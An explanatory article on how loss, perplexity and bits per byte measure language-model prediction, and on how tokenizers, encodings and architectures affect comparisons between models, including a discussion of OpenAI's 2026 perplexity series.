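# Bits per byte and pretraining loss as measures of AI capability

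## What do loss, perplexity and bits per byte measure?

Loss, perplexity and bits per byte measure how well a language model predicts text. A language model is a computer program that takes the beginning of a text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude write their answers one short piece at a time, choosing each piece at random according to these probabilities. To score a model, researchers take held-out text, which they kept out of its training, go through it from beginning to end, and record the probability that the model gave at each step to what came next.

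The test needs no exam questions or graders, and researchers can run it on any text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that AI developers compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards.

### Tokens, loss and perplexity

Before most language models process text, a fixed procedure called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes parts of words. GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, has a list of 50,257 tokens. Its tokenizer keeps "herd" whole but cuts "unicorns" into "unic" and "orns". At every position, the model gives each token on the list a probability of coming next, and these probabilities add up to one. Skeptric's *Measuring a Language Model* (2024), a worked tutorial, gives an example from a passage about unicorns that speak perfect English. After the word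 "perfect", the largest GPT-2 gave 64.6% to "English", 17.8% to "Spanish" and 2.3% to "Latin".

In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) explains the scoring with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose each word is one token and a model gives the four words the probabilities below, which are invented to make the arithmetic easy.

| Token | Probability | Negative natural log (nats) | Negative log to base 2 (bits) |
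|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1/16 | 2.77 | 4 |
| really | 1/32 | 3.47 | 5 |
| like | 1/4 | 1.39 | 2 |
| chocolate | 1/128 | 4.85 | 7 |
| Whole sentence | 1/262,144 | 12.48 | 18 |

The probability of the sentence is the product of its four token probabilities. Such products shrink towards zero quickly, so researchers take logarithms, which add where probabilities multiply. The loss is the average of the negative logs, which here is 12.48 ÷ 4 = 3.12 nats per token. A nat is the unit for natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits. Researchers also call this loss cross-entropy or log-perplexity. Halving the probability that a model gives the true token adds one bit to that token's loss, and a probability of zero would make the loss infinite, so a model does badly if it rules out tokens too confidently.

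Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here e^3.12, or about 22.6. This means that on average the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 22.6 equally likely tokens. A program that assigned equal probability to every token in GPT-2's list would have a perplexity of 50,257 and a loss of 10.8 nats. GPT-2 had a perplexity of 18.3 and a loss of 2.91 nats on the unicorn passage. For a fixed tokenizer, perplexity and loss always rank models the same way, and Pachocki treats them as equivalent.

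Loss varies widely from token to token, which an average doesn't show. When "unic" first appeared in Skeptric's passage, GPT-2 gave it a probability of 0.04%, a loss of 11.4 bits. The second time, the probability was 31% and the loss was 1.7 bits, because unicorns were already part of the context. The loss on the ending "orns" was close to zero both times.

### Why a predictor is also a compressor

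In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described an experiment in which a person guessed an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time. The record had a dash for every correct guess and the true letter for every wrong one. In one run, the subject guessed 89 of 129 letters correctly, so most of the record was dashes. Shannon pointed out that the record still contained all the information in the passage, because an exact twin of the guesser, who would make the same guesses, could rebuild the passage from it.

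The compression researcher Matt Mahoney argues in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* that humans are poor compressors, despite their command of language, because two people never agree exactly on how likely every sentence is. Two copies of a deterministic program assign the same probabilities, so they can take the role of the twins.

Arithmetic coding makes the scheme exact. It divides the line from 0 to 1 among all possible first tokens, giving each a stretch as long as its probability. It then divides the actual first token's stretch the same way, using the probabilities for the second token, and so on to the end of the text. In Skeptric's run, the opening word "In" had a probability of 1.7% and took the stretch from 0.2803 to 0.2972. The next word, "a", narrowed this to the stretch from 0.2804 to 0.2827. Each step multiplies the length of the stretch by the probability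 of one token, so the final length is the probability P of the entire text. Any number inside the final stretch identifies the text, and writing one down takes about −log₂ P binary digits, so a more probable text gets a shorter number.

To decode the text, a second copy of the model computes the same first division, finds the stretch that contains the number, writes out the matching token, and repeats for the next token.

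The actual code is only slightly longer than −log₂ P. To get its length, Yuan, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Information Capacity*, round −log₂ P up to a whole number and add one bit for the whole text, plus a small allowance for finite-precision arithmetic. The 231-character unicorn passage came to 197 bits, about 25 bytes. Sixteen of those bits encoded the end-of-text marker, to which GPT-2 had given a probability of about 0.001%.

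In practice, the copies of the model that compress and decompress the text must produce exactly the same probabilities. Skeptric found that GPT-2's probabilities differ minutely depending on whether the model processes a passage all at once or token by token, and had to recompute every step the slow way. *Comparing Text Compression Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Haddadi and Teahan, 2026) judged current models highly impractical as compressors because of the time and computing resources they need. These problems don't affect the measurement, because researchers rarely build the compressed file and can calculate its size by adding up the logarithms.

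Information theory also fixes how low the number can go. If text comes from a source with true probabilities ρ, and a model assigns probabilities p, the expected code length is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\rho}\left[-\log_2 p(x)\right] = H(\rho) + D(\rho\,\|\,p)$$

H is the entropy of the source, the unpredictability that remains even for a perfect predictor. D is the penalty for the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the true ones, and it is never negative. Training can reduce only D. Nobody can measure the two terms separately for natural language because nobody knows ρ, so we can't tell from a loss of 2 nats how much further the loss could fall. H also differs between kinds of text, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which text was used. For example, a model may well have a lower loss on legal boilerplate than on poetry even if it is no better at law than at poetry.

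### From loss to bits per byte

Loss and perplexity are averages per token, and different tokenizers split text differently. When tokens are longer, the model makes fewer predictions, but each one covers more text and is usually harder. Per-token averages for two models with different tokenizers are therefore in different units.

The remedy is to divide the total cost by something that does not depend on the model. Let a text have T tokens and B bytes, and let the loss be ℓ nats per token. The total cost is Tℓ nats. Dividing by ln 2 (about 0.693) turns nats into bits, and dividing by B spreads the bits over the bytes:

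$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{T}{B}\times\frac{\ell}{\ln 2}$$

"I really like chocolate" has 4 tokens and 23 bytes, counting the spaces, so its 18 bits come to 0.78 bits per byte.

Converting loss per token to bits per byte can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose model A has a loss of 2.0 nats per token and its tokenizer produces 0.25 tokens per byte, while model B has a loss of 2.3 nats at 0.20 tokens per byte. A has the better perplexity, about 7.4 against 10.0. On the same 1,000 bytes of text, A makes 250 predictions, for a total loss of 500 nats, or 721 bits. B makes 200 predictions, for a total of 460 nats, or 664 bits. B therefore compresses the text better, at 0.66 bits per byte against 0.72, because it makes fewer predictions, even though they are worse on average. Haddadi and Teahan found a related oddity across datasets, where a language model compressed some datasets less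 well than others despite modelling them more accurately.

Uncompressed text takes 8 bits per byte, so a score of 1 means that the text would shrink to an eighth of its size. Skeptric's tutorial gives 0.104 "bits per byte" for the unicorn passage, but because of an extra division by eight, that figure is the compressed size as a fraction of the original. The correct score is 197 bits divided by 231 bytes, or about 0.85 bits per byte.

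Older papers often report bits per character instead. *LLMZip* (2023), a study of compression with language models, calculates it by dividing the average bits per token by the average number of characters per token. For unaccented English the result equals bits per byte, because UTF-8, the standard encoding for text, stores each such letter in one byte. A Chinese character usually takes three bytes, so a model that needs 6 bits per character needs only 2 bits per byte. The character count can also be ambiguous, since Unicode allows "é" either as a single symbol or as an "e" followed by a separate accent. The byte count is unambiguous once the encoding is fixed, but it depends on which encoding is used. The same English text in UTF-16 has about twice as many bytes, so its bits per byte would be about half as high.

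Bits per word divides the same total by the number of words. Shannon calculated 11.82 bits per word from word frequencies alone, or 2.62 bits per letter at 4.5 letters per word. The unit works tolerably for English but badly for languages written without spaces. Per-word figures also get confused with per-token figures. Skeptric points out that the documentation of a popular software library gives a perplexity for the WikiText-2 test set averaged over GPT-2's tokens, while the figures in the literature are averaged over words.

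### Shannon, the Hutter Prize and the Pile

Shannon wanted to find out how predictable English is. If the 26 letters and a space were all equally likely, each symbol would carry 4.76 bits. Taking letter frequencies into account lowers this to about 4.0 bits, and using the frequencies of three-letter groups lowers it to about 3.1. Tables for much longer groups did not exist, so he relied on people's extensive knowledge of the statistics of English. A subject was given samples from a biography of Thomas Jefferson and kept guessing the next letter until they got it right. When the subject could see the preceding 100 letters, the first guess was correct in 80 of 100 samples.

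The number of guesses needed at each letter contains the same information as the text, because an identical twin of the guesser could recover the text from those numbers. Shannon used their frequencies to bound the entropy between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. He had only a hundred samples from one book and acknowledged considerable sampling error, but the bounds have held up rather well. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, replayed the game on web text with four language models and found code lengths within Shannon's bounds at 100 characters of context.

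They also found that the number of bits needed per character kept falling slowly as the preceding text grew to about 10,000 characters, with no sign of a plateau. A bits-per-byte figure therefore depends on how much preceding text the model was given, as well as on the text itself. Mahoney estimates that capitals and punctuation add about a quarter of a bit per character for most of the best compressors. Shannon's alphabet had neither, so his range is not a target for modern scores.

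Mahoney later linked predictability to intelligence in *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence* (1999) and in the rationale for his benchmark. His argument starts from Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. Suppose a program could compute the probability P(s) that people produce any string s. For a question q, it could then calculate the probability of each answer a as P(qa) ÷ P(q) and draw its reply from that distribution. Its replies would follow exactly the same distribution as people's answers. In the 1999 paper, Mahoney adds that optimal compression is harder than winning the game, because a judge has only a rough sense of what people would say, so a machine can win without matching people exactly.

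This argument is about a perfect model. It does not establish how much more capable a model becomes when it improves from 0.70 to 0.68 bits per byte. Mahoney's answer to the question of whether his benchmark would lead to AI was "That is not known."

The Hutter Prize, which the AI theorist Marcus Hutter has funded since 2006, offers money for losslessly compressing one gigabyte of Wikipedia. The prize's page, *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, lists a record of 110,793,128 bytes, or about 0.89 bits per byte, set by Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll in September 2024.

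The Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest* questions and answers illustrate why compressing text well should take understanding, using a Wikipedia passage on markup languages with twelve words blanked out. A reader with no English can do little more than copy nearby words into the gaps. A reader who knows English can supply "represented" from the grammar, and "two" by counting the kinds of reference listed later in the sentence. Only someone who knows markup languages will fill in "attribute values". A program that can confidently predict a missing word needs almost no bits to encode it.

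The example is persuasive for some of the bits, but a score averages over all of them, and a model also saves bits by learning spelling, page formatting and stock phrases. Mahoney concedes that the Wikipedia file contains tags that compress easily and user IDs that hardly compress at all. Researchers have since gathered a good deal of evidence on how closely lower scores correspond to greater ability.

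The contest counts the size of the decompressor as well as the compressed file, because otherwise a contestant could hide a copy of the original file inside the program. This rules out large trained models. On a smaller 100-megabyte Wikipedia file, OpenAI reported 0.93 bits per byte for the largest GPT-2, compared with 1.22 for the prize's 2017 winner. But GPT-2's 1.56 billion parameters would take up about 3 gigabytes at two bytes each, some thirty times the size of the file. AI developers, by contrast, leave out the model's size and guard against memorisation by testing on held-out text. This works only to the extent that they keep the text out of the training data, which is hard to guarantee for anything public.

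By 2019, researchers were already using bits per byte, bits per character or perplexity, depending on the test set. In *The Pile*, Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) recommended bits per byte for their 825-gibibyte dataset of mostly English text. The research group EleutherAI assembled the dataset from 22 sources, including medical papers, court opinions, computer code, subtitles and emails from the energy company Enron. Gao and colleagues set aside 0.1% of it for validation and another 0.1% for testing. They preferred bits per byte because it does not depend on the tokenization scheme and avoids the ambiguity of Unicode characters, and they gave the conversion formula above. GPT-2's tokenizer produces 0.29335 tokens per byte across the Pile, so each nat of GPT-2's loss per token there equals 0.42 bits per byte. They also warned against comparing one model's raw scores across the 22 parts,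 because the parts differ in entropy.

### Base models and post-trained models

In pretraining, the first stage of building a model, developers adjust its parameters to reduce the loss on a very large body of text. Yuan and colleagues note that this is the same as minimising the expected compressed length of that text. The result is a base model, which continues documents. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, since exam papers and web forums contain both patterns.

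Everything after that is post-training, including training on examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more probable when they earn a reward, such as when a program passes its tests. Raschka's summary is that pretraining gives the model knowledge and post-training lets the model access it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that reinforcement learning teaches models, among other things, to solve science problems, write code and be helpful and honest assistants. He stresses that pretraining loss does not depend on this stage.

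Developers normally measure loss on the base model because post-training shifts a model's probabilities away from the likely next words of an ordinary document and towards what a good assistant would write. A model's loss on ordinary text can rise while it becomes more useful, so a post-trained model's score would reflect both how well it learned to predict text and how much post-training changed it. The chart that OpenAI published with Pachocki's proposal shows only base models, scored on held-out code. It runs from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and an internal model, and Astra's point shows its loss before any post-training.

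## Does counting bytes instead of tokens remove the tokenizer's influence?

Counting bytes removes most of the tokenizer's influence. Dividing by bytes puts different models' scores in the same unit, but the tokenizer also affects the total loss. The usual calculation leaves out some of the probability a model gives a text, and small choices in how the test is run can favour models with longer tokens. The missing probability usually changes the score by less than half a percent, whereas comparing losses per token without conversion can be off by more than 10%.

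### One text, many tokenizations

A tokenizer splits a given text in one standard way, but its list of tokens usually allows many others. *Between words and characters* (2021), a history of tokenization, gives the example of a list containing "cat", "at" and "foster cat", which allows several ways to split "my foster cat". The number of possible tokenizations grows exponentially with the length of the text.

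A language model gives each of these token sequences its own probability, and the probability of the text is their sum:

$$P(D) = \sum_{T} P(T)$$

Here D is the text and T runs over every token sequence that spells it. Researchers call this summation marginalising over tokenizations. The usual score uses only the probability of the standard tokenization. Because it leaves out the other sequences, it is higher than the true bits per byte whenever the model gives them any probability, and equal to it otherwise.

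Suppose a text consists only of the word "cat", and a model gives its four tokenizations the invented probabilities below. (The example ignores the marker that ends a text.)

| Tokenization | Probability |
|---|---|
| cat (standard) | 16/256 |
| c + at | 2/256 |
| ca + t | 1/256 |
| c + a + t | 1/256 |
| All four | 20/256 |

The standard tokenization alone takes 4 bits, or 1.33 bits per byte. The summed probability corresponds to 3.68 bits, or 1.23 bits per byte, so the usual score is about 9% too high. A compressor that always encodes the standard tokenization would still need 4 bits, about a third of a bit more than necessary, because it reserves space for token sequences that it never sends.

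### How large is the gap?

Adding up every term is impossible for a text of any length. Cao and Rimell (2021), in *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations*, estimated the sum by sampling. They trained one language model on English news and another on German news, each with a list of about 50,000 tokens. Their tokenizer was of a kind that can also compute how likely each alternative tokenization is. For every test document they drew 128 tokenizations from this distribution, Q, and had the language model score each one. The simplest version of their estimate uses the identity

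$$P(D) = \mathbb{E}_{T\sim Q}\left[\frac{P(T)}{Q(T\,|\,D)}\right]$$

Dividing by Q keeps tokenizations that are sampled more often from counting too much. The table gives the standard per-word perplexity and the best estimate from Cao and Rimell's main comparison. The last column is calculated from the other figures, because bits per byte are proportional to the logarithm of per-word perplexity.

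| Test text | Standard perplexity | Best estimate of the sum | Fall in perplexity | Fall in bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English news | 22.62 | 22.56 | 0.3% | 0.09% |
| English Wikipedia | 60.22 | 59.71 | 0.8% | 0.21% |
| English scientific abstracts | 179.20 | 175.87 | 1.9% | 0.36% |
| German web pages | 194.02 | 192.21 | 0.9% | 0.18% |

Cao and Rimell concluded that the gap can be significant, especially on text unlike the training data, and that researchers may be underestimating how well models generalise. That is a fair reading of the perplexities, but the gap looks much smaller in bits per byte.

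The true gaps are probably somewhat larger, since 128 samples miss some of the probability. With the simplest sampling method, the estimate for the German web pages was 206.89, which is worse than the standard score, although the full sum cannot be worse. However, only about five tokenizations per document contributed much on the scientific abstracts, where the gap was widest.

Cao and Rimell's study of repeated words helps explain why the alternatives add so little. On the scientific abstracts, repeated words had an average loss of 9.94 when they first appeared, 3.97 when they reappeared in the same tokenization, and 14.93 when they reappeared in a different one. A model trained only on standard tokenizations gives very little probability to a word that is split differently.

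Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, ran a similar test on a range of newer models and datasets. In most cases the gap was no larger than 0.5% of the log-likelihood, but it grew on text with long, complex words. The larger gap could matter for languages such as Finnish and Turkish, which build long words from many parts.

For a model at 0.70 bits per byte, a 0.5% gap is 0.0035 bits per byte. A gap of that size could reverse the order of two nearly tied models if one spreads more probability over alternative tokenizations, but it is too small to explain the difference between a weak model and a strong one.

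### From token probabilities to byte probabilities

Researchers can also get a token-based model to predict text one byte at a time. They can't simply tokenize the text so far and see which token the model expects next, because this gives wrong probabilities when the text stops in the middle of a word. Suppose it stops at "hypot". If the tokenizer normally turns "hypothesis" into a single token, the model has almost never seen the tokens for "hypot" followed by a token for "hesis", so it will give the letter "h" far too low a probability. Phan et al. (2024) call this tokenization bias in *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles*.

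The correct calculation has four steps:

1. List the token sequences that begin with the text so far and whose last token runs past its end.
2. Multiply the token probabilities within each sequence to get the probability of that sequence.
3. Add up the results, which gives the probability that a text starts this way.
4. Group the sequences by the first byte after the text so far, and divide each group's total by the overall sum.

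For "hypot", suppose the list consists of "hypothesis" with probability 0.006, "hyp" + "othermia" with 0.001, "hypot" + "enuse" with 0.002 and "hypot" + "ension" with 0.001. These probabilities sum to 0.010. The first two sequences continue with "h", so the probability of "h" is 0.007 ÷ 0.010, or 70%. The probability of "e" is 30%.

A real vocabulary produces a much longer list of token sequences. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase et al., 2025) arranges them in a tree, so that sequences with the same beginning share a branch, and keeps only those the tokenizer could have produced. Someone who only wants to continue an unfinished word can sample one sequence from the tree according to the probabilities, then go back to generating ordinary tokens. Generating a whole text byte by byte is slower, because the program repeats the calculation at every byte. *From Language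 Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (Vieira et al., 2024) gives an exact algorithm and approximate ones that save time by leaving out improbable sequences.

None of this artificially improves a model's score. Multiplying the next-byte probabilities over an entire text gives the probability of the text. The result is the true sum from the previous section if the method counts every tokenization, and is close to the usual score if it counts only standard ones.

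The conversion is more useful for seeing where in a text two models differ. Their tokens end in different places, so only their byte losses can be compared position by position. The conversion also lets researchers average the predictions of models with different vocabularies, one of the uses Phan and colleagues had in mind when they chose bytes as a shared alphabet. Some newer models read bytes directly and need no conversion.

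### Boundaries, context and vocabulary size

Scoring the beginning and end of a text differently can change the result more than marginalising does, at least for short texts. Leaving out the 16 bits for the end-of-text marker would lower GPT-2's score on the unicorn passage from 0.85 to 0.78 bits per byte.

A similar problem arises at the beginning. Many models are meant to receive a special token that marks the start of a document. If the evaluator leaves it out, the model has no context for predicting the first real token, and evaluation software often doesn't score that token. Its bytes may still count in the denominator. In "I really like chocolate", skipping "I" would lower the score from 0.78 to 0.61 bits per byte. Skipping a token also lowers the score more for a model whose tokens are longer. These differences almost disappear on a long document, but some evaluators cut documents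 into short pieces, each with its own first token.

The length of the pieces matters too, because evaluators usually set it in tokens. A window of 2,048 tokens holds 8,192 bytes for a model whose tokenizer produces 0.25 tokens per byte, and 10,240 bytes at 0.20 tokens per byte, so the second model gets 25% more text as context. Scheibner and colleagues found that predictions keep improving as the preceding text grows to about 10,000 characters, so the extra context should lower the second model's score a little. Evaluators can avoid this by giving every model the same number of bytes.

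Vocabulary size does affect how well the model learns to predict. With a longer list of tokens, the same number of training tokens covers more text, but the model has to learn about more rare tokens and needs more parameters to store them. In *Scaling Laws with Vocabulary*, Tao and colleagues (2024) trained models with 33 million to 3 billion parameters and found that larger models do better with larger vocabularies. They estimated that Llama 2 70B, a Meta model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, should have had at least 216,000.

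Converting loss per token to bits per byte removes the difference in units between two models with different tokenizers, and most of what remains is a difference in how well they predict. The conversion doesn't correct for a badly chosen vocabulary, and it shouldn't, since a model that predicts text less well because of its tokenizer has a real weakness. In an objection to OpenAI's proposal, *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* (2026), the software engineer Andrew O'Shei argues that a model with byte-level tokens and one with a large vocabulary would have very different losses even if their capacity was identical. This is true of loss per token, but O'Shei overlooks the distinction between a difference in units and a difference in prediction.

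### Why bytes are a poor unit for comparing languages

UTF-8 uses more bytes for some scripts than for others. A Russian or Arabic letter takes two bytes, for example, and most Hindi characters take three. Languages also differ in how many characters they use to express the same thing. The table shows the word for "cat" in four languages, along with the score of an imaginary model that encodes the word in 9 bits in each language.

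| Language | Word | Characters | Bytes | Bits per character | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | cat | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Chinese | 猫 | 1 | 3 | 9.0 | 3.0 |
| Russian | кошка | 5 | 10 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Hindi | बिल्ली | 6 | 18 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The word is equally predictable for the model in all four languages, yet measured in bits per byte, the model appears six times better at Hindi than at English. Measuring in bits per character instead makes Chinese look very hard.

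Arnett, Chang and Bergen (2024), in *A Bit of a Problem*, measured how much the encoding matters for whole texts. They defined the byte premium between two languages as the ratio of the bytes each needs for the same content, and used translations to calculate it for 1,155 languages. Multiplying a bits-per-byte score by the language's byte premium relative to English gives bits per English-equivalent byte. For example, a score of 0.4 in a language with a premium of 2.5 becomes 1.0. A simpler solution is to test the model on translations of the same documents and compare the total number of bits. Neither method is perfect, since translated text may be more or less predictable than text originally written in the language.

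The byte premium affects comparisons between languages. It cannot change which of two models scores better on the same Hindi text, because both models' total losses are divided by the same number of bytes.

### Other ways to normalise loss

Bytes are not the only possible common denominator. Taylor and McCoy proposed the Weighted Perplexity Benchmark, which converts every model's perplexity to the value it would have if the same total loss were spread over the tokens of one reference tokenizer. If model B has perplexity PPL and uses n_B tokens for a text that the reference tokenizer cuts into n_A tokens, then

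$$\text{normalised PPL} = \text{PPL}^{\,n_B/n_A}$$

Taylor and McCoy tested 18 models on the WikiText-2 dataset, using as the reference Meta's Llama 3 tokenizer, which split the text into 288,768 tokens. Google's Gemma models used 2.1% more tokens, Alibaba's Qwen models 3.5% more, and Mistral's Mixtral models 13.8% more. Correcting for the difference in token counts raised the perplexity of Mixtral 8x7B from 4.10 to 4.99, an increase of 21.6%. Its loss rose by 13.8%, the same as the difference in token counts.

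Their results include four pairs of models whose order reverses after the correction. In each pair, the model listed first had the lower (better) perplexity before the correction and the higher perplexity after it.

| Models | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B and Gemma 3 27B | 4.10 and 4.74 | 4.99 and 4.90 |
| Qwen 3 30B-A3B and Llama 3.1 8B | 6.26 and 6.40 | 6.68 and 6.40 |
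| Qwen 2.5 3B and Llama 4 Scout | 8.42 and 8.84 | 9.09 and 8.81 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B | 9.80 and 10.20 | 10.63 and 10.20 |

Most of the ranking stayed the same even without a correction, because the differences between most of these models were larger than the differences between their tokenizers. All four reversals involved models with fairly similar scores.

Normalised perplexity always ranks models in the same order as bits per byte, since both divide the same total loss by a number that is the same for every model. It looks familiar to people who are used to perplexity but, unlike bits per byte, it requires everyone to agree on a reference tokenizer. A tokenizer that suits English prose may cut code or Hindi into very short pieces. Such corrections are easy to apply. For example, Ivanov used a tokenizer-independent version of log-perplexity in *At fixed perplexity, open weight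 models improve* to compare 19 models with publicly available weights.

Tao and colleagues took a different approach because they wanted to compare vocabularies of different sizes. Their unigram-normalised loss measures how much better a model predicts each token than a simple baseline that knows only how often the token occurs:

$$L_u = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log\frac{p(w_i\,|\,w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})}{p(w_i)}$$

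The numerator is the model's probability for token w_i given the preceding tokens, and the denominator is the token's overall frequency. If "chocolate" makes up one in 65,536 tokens and the model gives it a probability of 1/128, the model needs 9 fewer bits than the baseline to encode it. Tokens from a larger vocabulary tend to be rarer and harder to predict, but they are also harder for the baseline to predict, which cancels out much of the effect.

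However, the baseline still depends on the tokenizer. Suppose two models each encode the same 1,000 bytes of text in 700 bits. The first splits the text into 250 tokens, and the baseline needs 10 bits for each, or 2,500 bits in total. The second splits it into 200 tokens, and the baseline needs 11 bits for each, or 2,200 bits in total. The first model uses 7.2 fewer bits per token than its baseline and the second uses 7.5 fewer, so the second has the better unigram-normalised loss even though both compress the text equally well. The measure is reasonable for an experiment like Tao and colleagues', but bits per byte is better for comparing models from different developers.

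### Does OpenAI's loss series correct for the new tokenizer in GPT-4o?

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used the cl100k tokenizer, which has about 100,000 tokens. With GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI switched to o200k, which has about 200,000. A larger vocabulary usually cuts text into fewer, longer tokens, so the loss per token goes up even if the model is just as good. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted a concern that the series OpenAI published in November 2026 may not correct for this. His *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) also lists tokenizers among the reasons scores from different model families are hard to compare.

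Pachocki calls the measure perplexity and cross-entropy loss, which leaves it unclear whether the figures correct for the tokenizer. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes them as log-perplexity on a fixed set of held-out code from OpenAI's codebase. Log-perplexity normally means the average loss over each model's own tokens, but Ivanov uses the same word for a version that corrects for the tokenizer.

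OpenAI's losses are probably in nats per token. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's reply to Pachocki, gives a loss of about 0.904 for GPT-4o. If that were in bits per byte, GPT-4o would be compressing code about as well as GPT-2 compressed Wikipedia in 2019, which is hard to believe. It is still unclear whether OpenAI used each model's own tokens or converted all the losses to those of a single reference tokenizer.

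A new tokenizer can change a model's loss per token without changing its ability. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.91 nats per token, and a new tokenizer splits the same code into 3% fewer tokens. If the total loss stays the same, the loss per token rises by 0.028 to about 0.94 (0.91 ÷ 0.97). According to Cotra and colleagues, OpenAI's losses fell by about 0.022 per year before 2026, so this increase would cancel out about 15 months of that decline. By oaoage's figures, 0.028 is also the difference in loss between GPT-4o and the much larger GPT-4.5, which has a loss of about 0.876.

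The real difference in token counts may be smaller or larger than 3%. Both tokenizers are public, so anyone can compare them on public code, but only OpenAI can count the tokens in its held-out set.

If OpenAI didn't correct for the tokenizer change, the series makes GPT-4o and later models look worse relative to GPT-4 than they were, and some of the apparent slowdown after GPT-4 would not be real. The change could not explain why losses have fallen much faster since early 2026, because it happened two years earlier and raised the loss.

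Developers sometimes switch to shorter tokens, which has the opposite effect. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reports that the new tokenizer in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 increases token use by up to 35%. On a text with a 35% increase, a loss of 0.91 per token would drop to 0.67 even if the model had not improved.

The tokenizer also complicates comparisons of trends between companies. oaoage reports Kaplan's view that the levels of different developers' losses can't be compared, because each developer uses its own code to measure them, but the slopes can. However, a tokenizer that produces 10% more tokens makes both the loss per token and its yearly fall about 9% smaller. Percentage declines avoid this problem as long as each developer keeps the same tokenizer. OpenAI could answer the question about GPT-4o without revealing any of its code by publishing the tokens per byte for each model's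 tokenizer on the held-out set and saying which tokens the losses refer to.

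## Can models with different architectures and training data be compared by bits per byte?

Bits per byte can be used to compare models with most architectures. It works for any model that assigns an exact probability to a text, including models that read bytes instead of tokens, as long as the evaluator gives each model comparable context. Text diffusion models are harder to compare because researchers can usually calculate only a bound on the probability these models assign to a text. Differences in training data are a bigger problem than differences in architecture. A model does best on text that resembles its training data, so the choice of test text can determine which of two models scores better.

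### Models that read bytes

A byte-level model has no tokenizer and predicts one of 256 possible bytes at each step, so converting its average loss from nats to bits gives bits per byte. A text can be written as bytes in only one way, so the model loses no probability to alternative tokenizations.

A token of English covers four or five bytes, so a byte model has to make over four times as many predictions as a token model on the same text, which takes more computation. Researchers therefore compare models at equal compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual additions and multiplications a computer performs. At equal compute, a byte model built like an ordinary token model has to be much smaller, and it predicts worse.

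Newer designs get around this by grouping bytes. In the Byte Latent Transformer, which Meta introduced in 2024, a small model estimates how uncertain each next byte is, and a new group starts wherever the uncertainty passes a threshold. For example, the first letter of the answer to "Who composed the Magic Flute?" is hard to predict, but the rest of "Mozart" is easy once the "M" is given. A large network runs once per group, and small networks translate between groups and bytes.

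In *Byte Latent Transformer*, Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024) compared this design with token models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They kept the average number of bytes in each batch constant so that longer groups would not bring extra context. At a given amount of training compute, the byte models had about the same bits per byte as models with the Llama 3 tokenizer, or slightly lower. When two 8-billion-parameter models were trained with equal compute, the byte model averaged 61.1% on seven tasks and the token model averaged 60.0%. However, Pagnoni and colleagues lowered the byte model's threshold for the tests, which improved its answers but took more computation.

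*Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (Hwang, Wang and Gu, 2025) describes the H-Net, which learns where to place the boundaries during training. A two-stage H-Net also combines small groups into larger ones. Each training sequence held 8,192 bytes or 1,792 tokens, about the same amount of text, and the models in the table used almost the same compute per byte.

| Model | Bits per byte | Average task accuracy |
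|---|---|---|
| Token model | 0.756 | 53.3% |
| Byte model without grouping | 0.859 | 44.1% |
| H-Net, one stage | 0.755 | 53.6% |
| H-Net, two stages | 0.743 | 55.5% |

The two-stage H-Net's lead of 1.7% in bits per byte is probably real, since it also did better on the tasks and had a similar lead at a larger size (0.715 against 0.730). The one-stage model's lead of 0.001 is too small to be meaningful, because counting the alternative tokenizations that the usual score leaves out could lower the tokenized model's bits per byte by up to about 0.004.

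The result of a comparison also depends on the length of training. At the larger size, every H-Net started behind the token model. The two-stage version overtook it after 30 billion bytes of training text and the one-stage version after 100 billion, so a shorter experiment would have favoured the token model.

Results from 2026 seem to conflict on whether bytes or tokens are better, in large part because the experiments held different things equal. In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained byte models without built-in grouping. These had lower bits per byte than token models with the same number of parameters, but higher than token models with the same training compute. Both results can be true because a byte model does more computation with each parameter. The byte models also used two training techniques that the token models did not.

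In *The Efficiency Gap in Byte Modeling*, Lee, Yan and colleagues (2026) directly compared the compute that byte models and token models need to reach the same bits per byte. Their byte models needed 7.9 times as much compute as their token models to reach 1.0 bits per byte, but only 2.3 times as much to reach 0.8. They projected that the two kinds of model would perform equally well at about 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, but that is more than six times their largest training budget.

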